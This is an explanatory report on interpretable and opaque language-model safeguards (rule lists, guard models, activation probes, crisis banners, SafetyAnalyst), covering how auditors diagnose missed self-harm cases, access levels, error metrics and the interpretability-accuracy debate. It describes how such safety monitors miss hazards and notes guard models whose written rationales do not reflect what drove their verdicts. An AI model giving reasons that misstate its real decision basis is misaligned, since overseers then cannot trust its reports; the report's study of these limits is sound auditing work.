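# Interpretable and Opaque Safeguards for Language Models: What Clinicians, Educators and Regulators Can Diagnose

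## What a safeguard is and what an auditor can see of it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large body of writing. Health services and schools use these models to answer patients' questions and tutor students, and people also talk about personal distress with general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model that explains fractions well can still give dangerous advice to someone in a crisis, so developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any part of a language model system meant to prevent harmful output or to trigger a protective response, such as a message with a helpline number.

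Safeguards sometimes fail. A clinician, school or regulator who looks into a failure wants to know why it happened, and the answer depends on how much of the safeguard's decision path a person can read. The decision path is the series of steps by which a safeguard gets from its input to its decision. Some safeguards are interpretable by design, which means that a person can read the very quantities that fix the decision. Others are opaque: they give a decision whose actual basis nobody can read. (A common view holds that readable safeguards must be less accurate, and researchers dispute it.)

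An opaque decision can still come with an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the decision. A written rationale is a set of reasons that the model itself generates in ordinary language. Either can describe the decision path incorrectly.

### Kinds of safeguard

The simplest kind of safeguard is the keyword rule, a list of words or patterns with an action attached to each. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), reports that such rules need little computing power and are easy to interpret. But they miss anything the list doesn't cover.

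Trained refusal is part of the model itself. During training, developers reward the model for appropriate answers, and the resulting behaviour is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No line of text in the weights corresponds to "decline this request". In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes training Claude this way and also guiding it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so an outsider can read those instructions.

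A guard model is a separate model that judges prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* distinguishes guards with built-in definitions of "unsafe", such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, from guards that apply a policy the customer writes. Most older guards are trained classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of examples labelled under a policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the safe examples from the unsafe ones, without ever receiving the policy text as input.

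Probes are simple classifiers that work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they went from a diagnostic technique, used to find out what information a model holds and where, to a working safety monitor. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built one of the simplest kinds to detect violations of written rules. They took ten pairs of texts, each with one compliant text and one violating text, and recorded the model's activations at the last token (roughly, the last word) of every text. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction in the space of activations. A new text's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction, which takes a single multiplication of two lists of numbers.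 Probes need little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that they performed comparably to medium-sized language model monitors with about a millionth of the computation. But an auditor can't tell what a probe detects just by looking at its direction, and the builders' description only states what they intended it to detect. On unfamiliar data, Sadhu and colleagues' probe did no better on average than a simple count of words.

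Crisis messages are the safeguard that users notice. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small classifier on active conversations and shows a banner with helplines when the classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts or fiction centred on suicide. The model may also write a helpline number in its response, sometimes the same one, because of its training or system prompt, which are unrelated to the classifier. Anthropic tells users on its help page that crisis resources may appear in a banner or in Claude's responses.

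### Detecting a failure and diagnosing it

An auditor detects a failure by establishing that a person at risk wrote something and no protective response followed, and diagnoses it by finding where the decision path went wrong. There are three main possibilities. The safeguard may not have recognised the hazard, it may have recognised the hazard but triggered no action, or every part may have worked as specified while the written policy was wrong. The first calls for better recognition, the second for a changed link between recognition and response, and the third for a revised policy.

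Developers sometimes publish their own diagnoses of safeguard failures. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had escaped blocking, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. That is a failure of recognition, and OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds. It also wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long conversations, so ChatGPT might give a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. An outsider cannot tell from that description whether the model stops detecting the danger or detects it and still responds badly.

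A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, contains allegations of the other two kinds. According to Tech Policy Press, his parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. If so, the systems recognized the risk, and something else failed. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* in the suit adds a claim about the policy. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse outright with one to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reported the allegation that October as a relaxation of safeguards. A model that followed such instructions perfectly could still fail the user, and inspecting its weights would reveal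 no malfunction.

OpenAI contests these allegations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denies ChatGPT caused the death and says it directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. If a helpline referral counts as acting, then by that account the system acted repeatedly, and the dispute is about whether a referral was enough, which is a question about policy.

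### One message, four safeguards

A fifteen-year-old ends a session with a school's history tutor by typing, "You can delete my essay notes after Friday. I won't need them." The student may be changing classes or may be saying goodbye, and a school counsellor would want to ask which. No alert goes out, and the counsellor later wants to know why. The message and the outputs below are invented, but the safeguards follow real designs.

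With a rule list, an auditor can find the answer in a minute. The list contains everything the safeguard uses to decide, so the auditor can read through "suicide", "kill myself" and a few dozen similar phrases and see that nothing in the message matches. The failure is harder to repair than to diagnose, because a new rule for "won't need" would also raise alerts for students who are dropping a course.

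A scored list of harms gives an auditor more to examine. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) uses two language models to list the harms and benefits that could follow from a prompt, with the likelihood, extent and immediacy of each effect. A formula with 28 weights, all open to inspection, then combines the entries into a verdict. If an auditor of the tutor finds only "student loses notes" on the list, the models did not detect the hazard. If the list includes "possible self-harm, low likelihood" but the weight is too small to affect the verdict, the auditor can change the weight and rerun the case. This safeguard is interpretable by design from the list onwards, but why the models left out an entry is as hard to determine as the reason for any other language model output.

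A guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. For the student's message, the rationale might state that the policy covers explicit statements of intent and that the message contains none. The auditor can check this against the policy. If the policy omits indirect hints, the school can rewrite it the same afternoon without retraining the guard, because the guard receives the policy at the time of use. But the rationale may not reflect what determined the verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the guard warns that its reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy. Sadhu and colleagues tested a different guard that usually cited the right clause, yet its verdict barely changed when they swapped that clause for a permissive one.

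The last safeguard, OpenAI's moderation service, gives scores between 0 and 1 in three self-harm categories (content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's own intent, and instructions), without reasons. If the student's message scores 0.04 for intent, the auditor can read that score, the category's definition and OpenAI's own test results, but none of these explains why the message received that score. An OpenAI data sheet reports the classifier's performance as 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

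The auditor can still experiment by rewording the message, sending it again and checking how the score changes. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a perturbation-based post-hoc explanation, and cautions that altered inputs can be unnatural enough to give a false picture of the original decision. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so an auditor who repeats the test next year may be testing a different classifier.

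Even so, an auditor can use a score alone to tell whether the safeguard recognised a hazard. A logged score of 0.04 suggests that it did not, and a logged score of 0.93 with no alert suggests that a later step failed. The figures in the Raine complaint are evidence of this kind, and they came from an opaque classifier.

Real products chain these safeguards together, which affects what an auditor can read. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and then has a reasoning guard review the messages they flag. It does this partly to save computing, since safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total in some of its recent launches, and partly for accuracy. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning guard writes rationales only for flagged messages, so a message with a low first-stage score,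 such as 0.04, has no rationale for an auditor to read.

The fault may also lie in the safeguard's input. If the student had written three weeks earlier that nothing mattered any more, the remark about the notes would read differently, but a safeguard that checks one message at a time would not receive the earlier message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs into later conversations and that the company keeps only for a limited time. An auditor who could obtain one would learn what context the model had.

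### Access levels

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the access level, meaning what the auditor may inspect.

| Access level | What the auditor can inspect | What it could establish about the student's message |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies, banners, alerts | No alert went out |
| Written rationales | The reasons a guard model states | The grounds the guard gave |
| Internal activations and weights | The numbers inside the model, which the auditor can also alter | Whether the model registered a sign of risk, and whether that sign affected the output |
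| The developer's documents | Policies, system prompts, test results, records of deployment | Whether the policy covered indirect hints |

The literature uses other names for these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the first level black-box, full access to the model's internals white-box, and access to documents, code and data outside-the-box. It uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and system prompts without the model's weights, which is typically what an organisation has when it deploys another company's model. A hospital or school with its own installation may be in that position. According to the same paper, an outside regulator typically starts with only the outputs. The levels are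 not cumulative, since someone with all of a model's weights but no documents still cannot check the developer's methods or data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query a system and see its outputs, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude this way, using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm. But Casper and colleagues point out that outputs do not let an auditor study filters separately from the rest of the system. If no helpline appears, the auditor cannot tell from the output alone whether the classifier missed the message or the banner failed to load. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a modest remedy in which auditors, even at the lowest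 of its four levels of assurance, could switch the safety classifiers on and off and read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer.

### Counting errors when the hazard is rare

Suppose the tutor receives 10,000 messages in a month, 10 of them from students at real risk. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real hazards that a safeguard catches. At 90% sensitivity, it catches 9 of the 10. Specificity is the share of harmless cases it lets through. At 98% specificity, it wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Staff therefore receive roughly 209 alarms, of which 9 are right. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is about 4%.

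F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The F1 score for the tutor is about 0.08, where 1 would be perfect. On a test set of 5,000 risky and 5,000 harmless messages, the same safeguard would have the same sensitivity and specificity, but its precision would rise to 98% and its F1 score to 0.94. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark therefore can't be used to predict how many alarms will be false in a school.

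*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate assumed in the example. At that rate, only about 2% of the alarms would be right. The example also assumes that someone knows which 10 messages are the real ones. Clinicians who rated the model's responses to mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

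Most classifiers give each message a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC ignores that threshold and measures the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A safeguard can therefore rank messages well and still classify them badly if its threshold is poorly set. Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.908 for the guard model Qwen3Guard on cases of rule-breaking, but an F1 of only 0.158 at its default threshold. They then reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs, without reading any of the guard's decision path, and F1 rose to 0.804.

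### What each auditor has to decide

For a clinician deciding whether to rely on a tool, its average performance matters less than the situations in which it fails. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The second figure is more relevant to a clinician whose patients talk to a chatbot for hours. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, so the results describe the model rather than the exact product a patient would use.

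To decide whether to buy a tool, a school needs the error counts, because it must have enough staff to handle 209 alarms a month. Later, a counsellor looking at a single alert must decide whether to call a student out of class, and a precision of 4% is little help with that. The counsellor needs to know what in the message set off the alarm, so a readable decision path would be most useful here, if it can be trusted.

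A regulator decides whether a product complies with the law or with the developer's promises. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm states that Claude.ai displays a banner when its systems detect that a user may be expressing thoughts of either, and that Anthropic regularly evaluates and updates those systems. A regulator can use test accounts to check whether the banner appears, but needs Anthropic's records to check the evaluations.

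## The theoretical dispute over accuracy and interpretability

An interpretable safeguard helps a counsellor act on an alert by showing what triggered it, but students are worse off if it misses more of those who need help than an opaque safeguard would. Machine learning researchers have argued for years about whether making a model interpretable must reduce its accuracy. Most of that debate concerns models that predict loan defaults, re-arrests or hospital deaths from tables of measured variables, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to a safeguard that processes messages.

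### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Many developers train a second, simpler model to reproduce most of the black box's outputs, then present the second model as an explanation of the first.

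Rudin objects that explaining a black box with a second, simpler model produces explanations that "must be wrong". If the simpler model computed exactly what the black box does, the two would be the same model, and nobody would need both. The simpler model must therefore differ from the black box somewhere, and the reader doesn't know where. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

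An explanatory model can match every output of the original model and still compute those outputs differently. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a proprietary score, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, included race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

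This reasoning applies to an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but a narrower statement can be exactly true. If someone claims that a message would have triggered an alert had it contained the words "kill myself", an auditor can check by sending the altered message. Rudin considers such counterfactual explanations insufficient because many different changes could flip a decision and the most useful one varies from person to person. That is a serious fault for an auditor who wants to know why a safeguard missed a case, although the explanation can still be accurate.

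Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than interpretable models, and offers a technical reason why an equally accurate interpretable model should often exist. This matters because criticising explanations would achieve little if black boxes were simply more accurate.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give it a formal definition. Take a family of models F, and let L(f) be the loss of a model f on the training data, for instance the share of cases it gets wrong. If f* is the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

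R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

It is the set of all models in the family whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss. If the best model gets 28% of cases wrong and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that gets at most 29% wrong.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give a geometric reason why a large Rashomon set should contain simple, readable models. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions, then every ball of radius δ inside the set contains at least one simple model. The set therefore holds at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it, and a larger set has room for more balls.

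The proof assumes that simple models lie close to complicated ones. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption for decision trees, where shallow trees approximate deeper ones well. The set of models with nearly equal accuracy must also be large, and they argue that noise can make it so. When chance decides part of an outcome, as it does with loan defaults or recoveries from illness, a complicated model has little real pattern left to exploit and tends to fit accidents in the training data, so many models perform about equally well. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard methods, which can give a hint of the set's size without measuring it. Similar results from all of them are a sign that a search for an interpretable model may succeed.

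That search can be hard. One version looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that solved this problem in under a minute for a set of Florida arrest records. It produced three rules that use only age, sex and the number of prior offences. Their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

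Rudin therefore suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### The pneumonia model

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from hospital care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a less accurate method that learned readable rules from the same kind of data had produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

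Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma variable, but it could not tell what else the networks had learned. It therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read and change.

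Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables, and trained a type of model that is both flexible and readable. It computes a patient's risk score as a sum:

risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one variable, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair. The model has 56 of these terms, and a clinician can view a graph of each. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a single term that an expert could delete or redraw. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team suspected the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, nobody had noticed those problems in the 1990s because the rule learner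 had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

Readers could recognize the problem in the graphs only if they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Graphs also become less useful as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. Such a display could easily omit a dangerous term that matters only for a rare kind of patient.

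### Replies from medicine

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that opaque decisions are already common in medicine. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London holds that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to produce and verify good results can matter more than being able to explain them.

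In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar recommendation in *The Lancet Digital Health*, but started from a premise closer to Rudin's. They argued that current explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients, and that developers should instead validate their models thoroughly on both their own and outside data. They also warned against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

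The pneumonia case is awkward for both positions because the asthma pattern made the model more accurate. The pattern would also have raised the model's score in a test on new patients from the same hospitals, or from other hospitals that treat asthmatics just as aggressively. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. London could answer that the model should then be tested in its intended use. The project planned a clinical trial, but the team judged it too risky to let a model nobody understood decide who stayed at home.

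In some settings, a test can establish reliability without that risk. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine methods that reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse radio data. They conclude that astronomers can trust an opaque method as long as other methods independently check its results. A school could do something similar by having counsellors review a random sample of the messages that its safeguard did not flag. If there were one real hazard per thousand messages, as in the earlier history tutor example, the counsellors would have to read a great many of them.

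A reliability figure also has limited scope. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that a comparison between a doctor and a model can have different results for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, with no obvious reason to prefer one level. Even a small update can also change a model's behaviour considerably. The Rashomon effect is another reason for caution, because models with indistinguishable test accuracy may process the data in substantially different ways (*Revisiting Rashomon*, 2021). Two crisis classifiers with the same score could therefore give different results once students start using new slang, and a school could not use the score to choose between them.

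In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. Many safeguards act autonomously in this sense. For example, when a classifier's score determines whether a user sees a helpline banner, no clinician reviews the score first.

In 2022, Sebastian Bordt and colleagues examined what happens when the party providing an explanation has an interest in the outcome. Different explanation methods, or different settings of the same method, can give different accounts of the same decision. Since there is usually no agreed correct account, a company can choose the one that suits it, and the recipient has little chance of proving it wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the purposes of laws that require companies to explain their algorithms.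 Their objection applies directly to a developer that has to explain to a court why its safeguard missed a crisis.

It applies much less to a clinician who uses an explanation to decide how much to rely on a tool. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Both positions could be correct, because the clinician can discard a poor explanation, while the court may have nothing else to rely on.

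### How large the trade-off is

The published comparisons on tables of variables mostly show small differences. In this table, accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right.

| Prediction | Measure | Best readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | Accuracy | 0.738 (additive risk model) | 0.727 (support vector machine) |
| Death from pneumonia | AUROC | 0.858 (additive model with pairs) | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
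| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUROC | 0.7833 (additive model with pairs) | 0.7835 (boosted trees) |
| Death from pneumonia, another dataset, 1990s | AUROC | 0.77 (logistic regression) | 0.86 (neural network) |

The loan figures are from Rudin and colleagues, who compared seven models on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The scores ran from 0.697 to 0.738, but each varied by about 0.02 from one test sample to the next, so the readable model's lead over the closest opaque ones matters less than the fact that it did no worse than they did. FICO had released the data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers did not expect an accurate readable model to exist.

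Caruana and colleagues reported the hospital figures. The last line shows a large gap of 0.09 in favour of the opaque model. The size of the gap depends on which readable model a team tries, since on the other pneumonia dataset the newer additive model beat logistic regression by about 0.014. Nobody reports how the additive model would have done on the dataset with the large gap.

Semenova and colleagues let decision trees grow deeper, or equations more complex, on 52 public datasets and recorded the error of the best model at each step. On every dataset, the error fell at first and then levelled off, while good models made up a shrinking share of all possible models. But the study compared trees with deeper trees, and simple equations with longer ones, so it does not show that either would match a neural network.

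Teams that develop readable models reported all of these results, and they had an incentive to tune those models well. Rudin suspects the opposite bias in the rest of the field, where reviewers often reject papers that find no difference and authors put little effort into tuning the methods they want to beat. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims that very sparse models perform similarly to black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, and the evidence supports a claim of about that breadth.

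### From tables to free text

Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, and says that the choice of algorithm does affect performance for images and sound. A student's message is unstructured text. In the pneumonia data, someone had already measured the blood pressure and recorded the asthma. For the history tutor's student, who no longer needed the essay notes, the variable that matters is something like "expects not to be here next week", which no one has recorded as a feature.

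One option is to treat words as the variables, which works when the vocabulary of the task is stable. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, give the example of medical devices, where phrases such as "implantable" and "non-invasive" correspond directly to categories of risk. Students in distress, however, do not use a standard vocabulary, as the message about the essay notes shows.

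The other option is to have a neural network turn the text into variables and then apply a readable model to those. Han and colleagues did this to sort 42,000 descriptions of medical devices from a Chinese register into three risk classes. A language model called BERT converted each description into 768 numbers, and logistic regression gave each number a weight. They describe logistic regression as clearly interpretable and slightly less accurate than the best of the traditional methods, while neural networks that used BERT's fuller output were more accurate still. The regression formula is as simple as the one that revealed the asthma problem, but it is of no use for diagnosis because the 768 numbers have no names. An auditor could see, for example, that number 212 has a weight of 0.4, but this wouldn't explain why the model put a device in the wrong class.

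The variables therefore need names as well. Rudin describes an attempt to provide something similar for images, using networks that identify birds. They compare parts of a new photograph with parts of stored training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the similarities to identify the bird. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them. A safeguard could compare a student's message with stored messages in the same way, and an auditor could then see which ones it had matched. The auditor still could not see why the network rated two messages as similar, because the network would compute the similarity itself.

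The harms that SafetyAnalyst names have the same limit, because language models list them. In any design of this kind, a readable rule can only use what the opaque stage passes on. If that stage misses a hint of suicide in 10 out of 100 hazardous messages, no choice of weights in the rule will recover those 10.

The Rashomon argument is also weaker for judgements about distress. These judgements are noisy, which favours a large set of equally good models, but all of them could be language models that differ in ways nobody can read. The argument depends on simple models that lie close to the complicated ones, and nobody has shown that short lists of words or concepts do nearly as well as a large language model at recognising indirect hints. The practical test still applies. If word counts, probes and guard models all perform about equally on a school's own messages, the school has reason to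 look for a readable safeguard.

### When a less accurate safeguard is still the better choice

Suppose that the readable safeguard does miss more hazards. It could still protect more people if audits repair enough of its failures. Let m be the number of hazards a safeguard misses and f the share of those misses that audits find and repair, with the subscript r for readable and o for opaque. The readable safeguard leaves fewer hazards uncaught if

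m_r(1 − f_r) < m_o(1 − f_o)

In an invented example with 100 real hazards, the readable safeguard misses 14 and the opaque one misses 10. If audits repair 50% of the readable safeguard's misses and 10% of the opaque one's, 7 misses remain against 9, so the readable safeguard is better. The two break even when 14(1 − f_r) = 9, which means audits repair about 36% of the readable safeguard's misses. If Rudin is right that the two kinds can be equally accurate, m_r equals m_o, and the readable safeguard is better whenever audits repair a larger share of its misses.

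A large gap in accuracy is much harder to make up. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that errs in 2% of cases and gives no explanations, and a doctor who errs in 15% but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate before trusting the tool. By the condition above, someone would have to find and repair about 87% of the doctor's errors to match the tool's accuracy, even if nobody repaired any of the tool's errors.

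For text, the repair share also depends on which part of the safeguard causes the misses. Suppose that the opaque stage causes 10 of the readable safeguard's 14 misses and the readable rule causes 4. An auditor who repairs every fault in the rule, but none in the opaque stage, reaches a repair share of only 29%. The readable safeguard then still has 10 misses, compared with 9 for the opaque safeguard. If the rule caused 10 misses and the opaque stage 4, the same auditor would reach 71%.

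An auditor also cannot assume that opaque safeguards are hard to repair. The pneumonia team knew how to correct its neural networks for asthma once the rule learner exposed the problem. Sadhu and colleagues greatly improved a guard model just by resetting its threshold. Readability is most useful for failures nobody has noticed yet, such as the chest-pain pattern, because an auditor can find them before anyone is harmed.

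False alarms should also be compared after audits and repairs. Suppose the readable safeguard raises 260 false alarms a month and the opaque one raises 200. If audits remove 30% of the readable safeguard's false alarms and 5% of the opaque one's, 182 and 190 remain. Repairing misses usually adds false alarms, as a new rule for "won't need" would. If the seven repairs to the readable safeguard add 40 a month and the single repair to the opaque one adds none, the readable safeguard raises 222 and the opaque one 190. With the readable safeguard, the school would then catch two more students at risk but have 32 more false alarms. It has to decide whether its counsellors can handle 16 extra false alarms for each additional student.

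The dispute depends on the value of f, which has to be measured. The Rashomon argument concerns whether accurate readable models exist, and London's concerns how to verify accuracy, so neither provides an estimate of f. People with a readable model may still overlook its errors, so estimating f requires giving auditors real or planted failures and counting how many they find and fix. A repair counts only if it still works on next month's messages.

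## Benchmark comparisons of readable and opaque safety classifiers

Audits can make up for a readable safeguard's extra misses only if those misses are few enough, and developers can estimate their number from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Developers run a classifier on every prompt and compare its verdicts with the labels. Several teams have built safety classifiers with readable parts and tested them this way, usually against opaque ones.

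### How SafetyAnalyst reaches a verdict

SafetyAnalyst, the source of the scored list in the history tutor example, exposes more of its decision path than the other designs below. For each prompt, it generates a tree of the possible consequences of a language model giving a helpful answer. The tree starts with the people and institutions that the answer could affect. Each branches into actions that could cause harm or benefit, and each action branches into effects. SafetyAnalyst labels every effect by likelihood (low means below 30%, high above 70%), extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and timing (immediate or later). One model with 8 billion parameters writes the harmful branches and another writes the beneficial ones. The developers trained both on 18.5 million entries that larger models generated for about 19,000 prompts.

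A formula then turns the tree into a single score:

H = Σ γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy

The sum runs over every effect in the tree. For a harm, W_action depends on the category of harmful action, such as deception or self-harm. For a benefit, W_action is −1, and γ discounts the benefit relative to a harm. The verdict is unsafe if H is above zero. Of the 28 weights, 16 are for the categories of harmful action, 2 for the likelihood of harms, 3 for the extent of harms, 5 for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and 2 for discounting benefits and later effects. The developers fitted all 28 to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

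A student might ask the history tutor how long a person can survive without food. The student may be writing about hunger strikes or may have an eating disorder. This example uses one harm and one benefit from the tree, with invented weights. The harm is damage to the student's health, with medium likelihood (0.5), substantial extent (0.9), immediate effect (1) and a weight of 0.8 for self-harm. The benefit is accurate information, with high likelihood (1), significant extent (0.6), immediate effect (1) and a discount of 0.2.

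Harm: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36

Benefit: 0.2 × (−1) × 1 × 0.6 × 1 = −0.12

H is 0.24, so the verdict is unsafe. If the model had labelled the harm as unlikely, and low likelihood had a weight of 0.05, the harm would count for only 0.036, H would be −0.084, and the verdict would be safe. An auditor could trace that miss to one label and one weight.

Real trees are much larger. On harmful prompts, the two models list an average of 15 stakeholders, with about four harmful actions per stakeholder and three or four effects per action. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 210 harmful effects and about 200 beneficial ones. Nobody will read 400 entries for every message a school wants to check. An auditor can sort them by size, as *SafetyAnalyst* does in a worked example that prints the top three harms and benefits for the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" The three harms add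 up to 0.35 and the three benefits to −0.39. The full score is −0.05, just on the safe side.

### What the weights reveal

Because the weights are public, an auditor can look for faults before the safeguard processes any messages. The weights reflect the labels on the 500 prompts. Defamation has the highest weight of the 16 categories, followed by child harm and self-harm. A hospital or school would probably not choose that order, but the operator can change the weights by hand.

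The formula gives unlikely harms a weight close to zero, which is a more serious problem for crisis detection. Most students who say they won't need their notes are dropping a course, so a well-calibrated model would label self-harm as unlikely, and the formula would ignore it. The same fault would affect every indirect hint of suicide, and an auditor could find it by reading one number. This fault resembles the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data.

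*SafetyAnalyst* reports that a benefit has only 7.59% of the importance of a harm. This is hard to reconcile with the phishing example, where each of the three benefits counts for 0.13. If each benefit were multiplied by 0.0759 and no other factor exceeded 1, none could count for more than about 0.076. Either the percentage means something else or one of the figures is wrong. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the formula is public.

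Some of the readable parts also make little difference to the verdict. The developers randomly shuffled one kind of label at a time and measured F1 again on ordinary prompts from WildGuardTest, which contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered F1 from 90.9 to 82.0 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but shuffling the extent labels lowered it only to 90.7, and shuffling the immediacy labels only to 90.5. Whether a harm is "significant" or "substantial", for example, hardly ever changes the outcome, so an auditor would learn little about the verdict by checking it.

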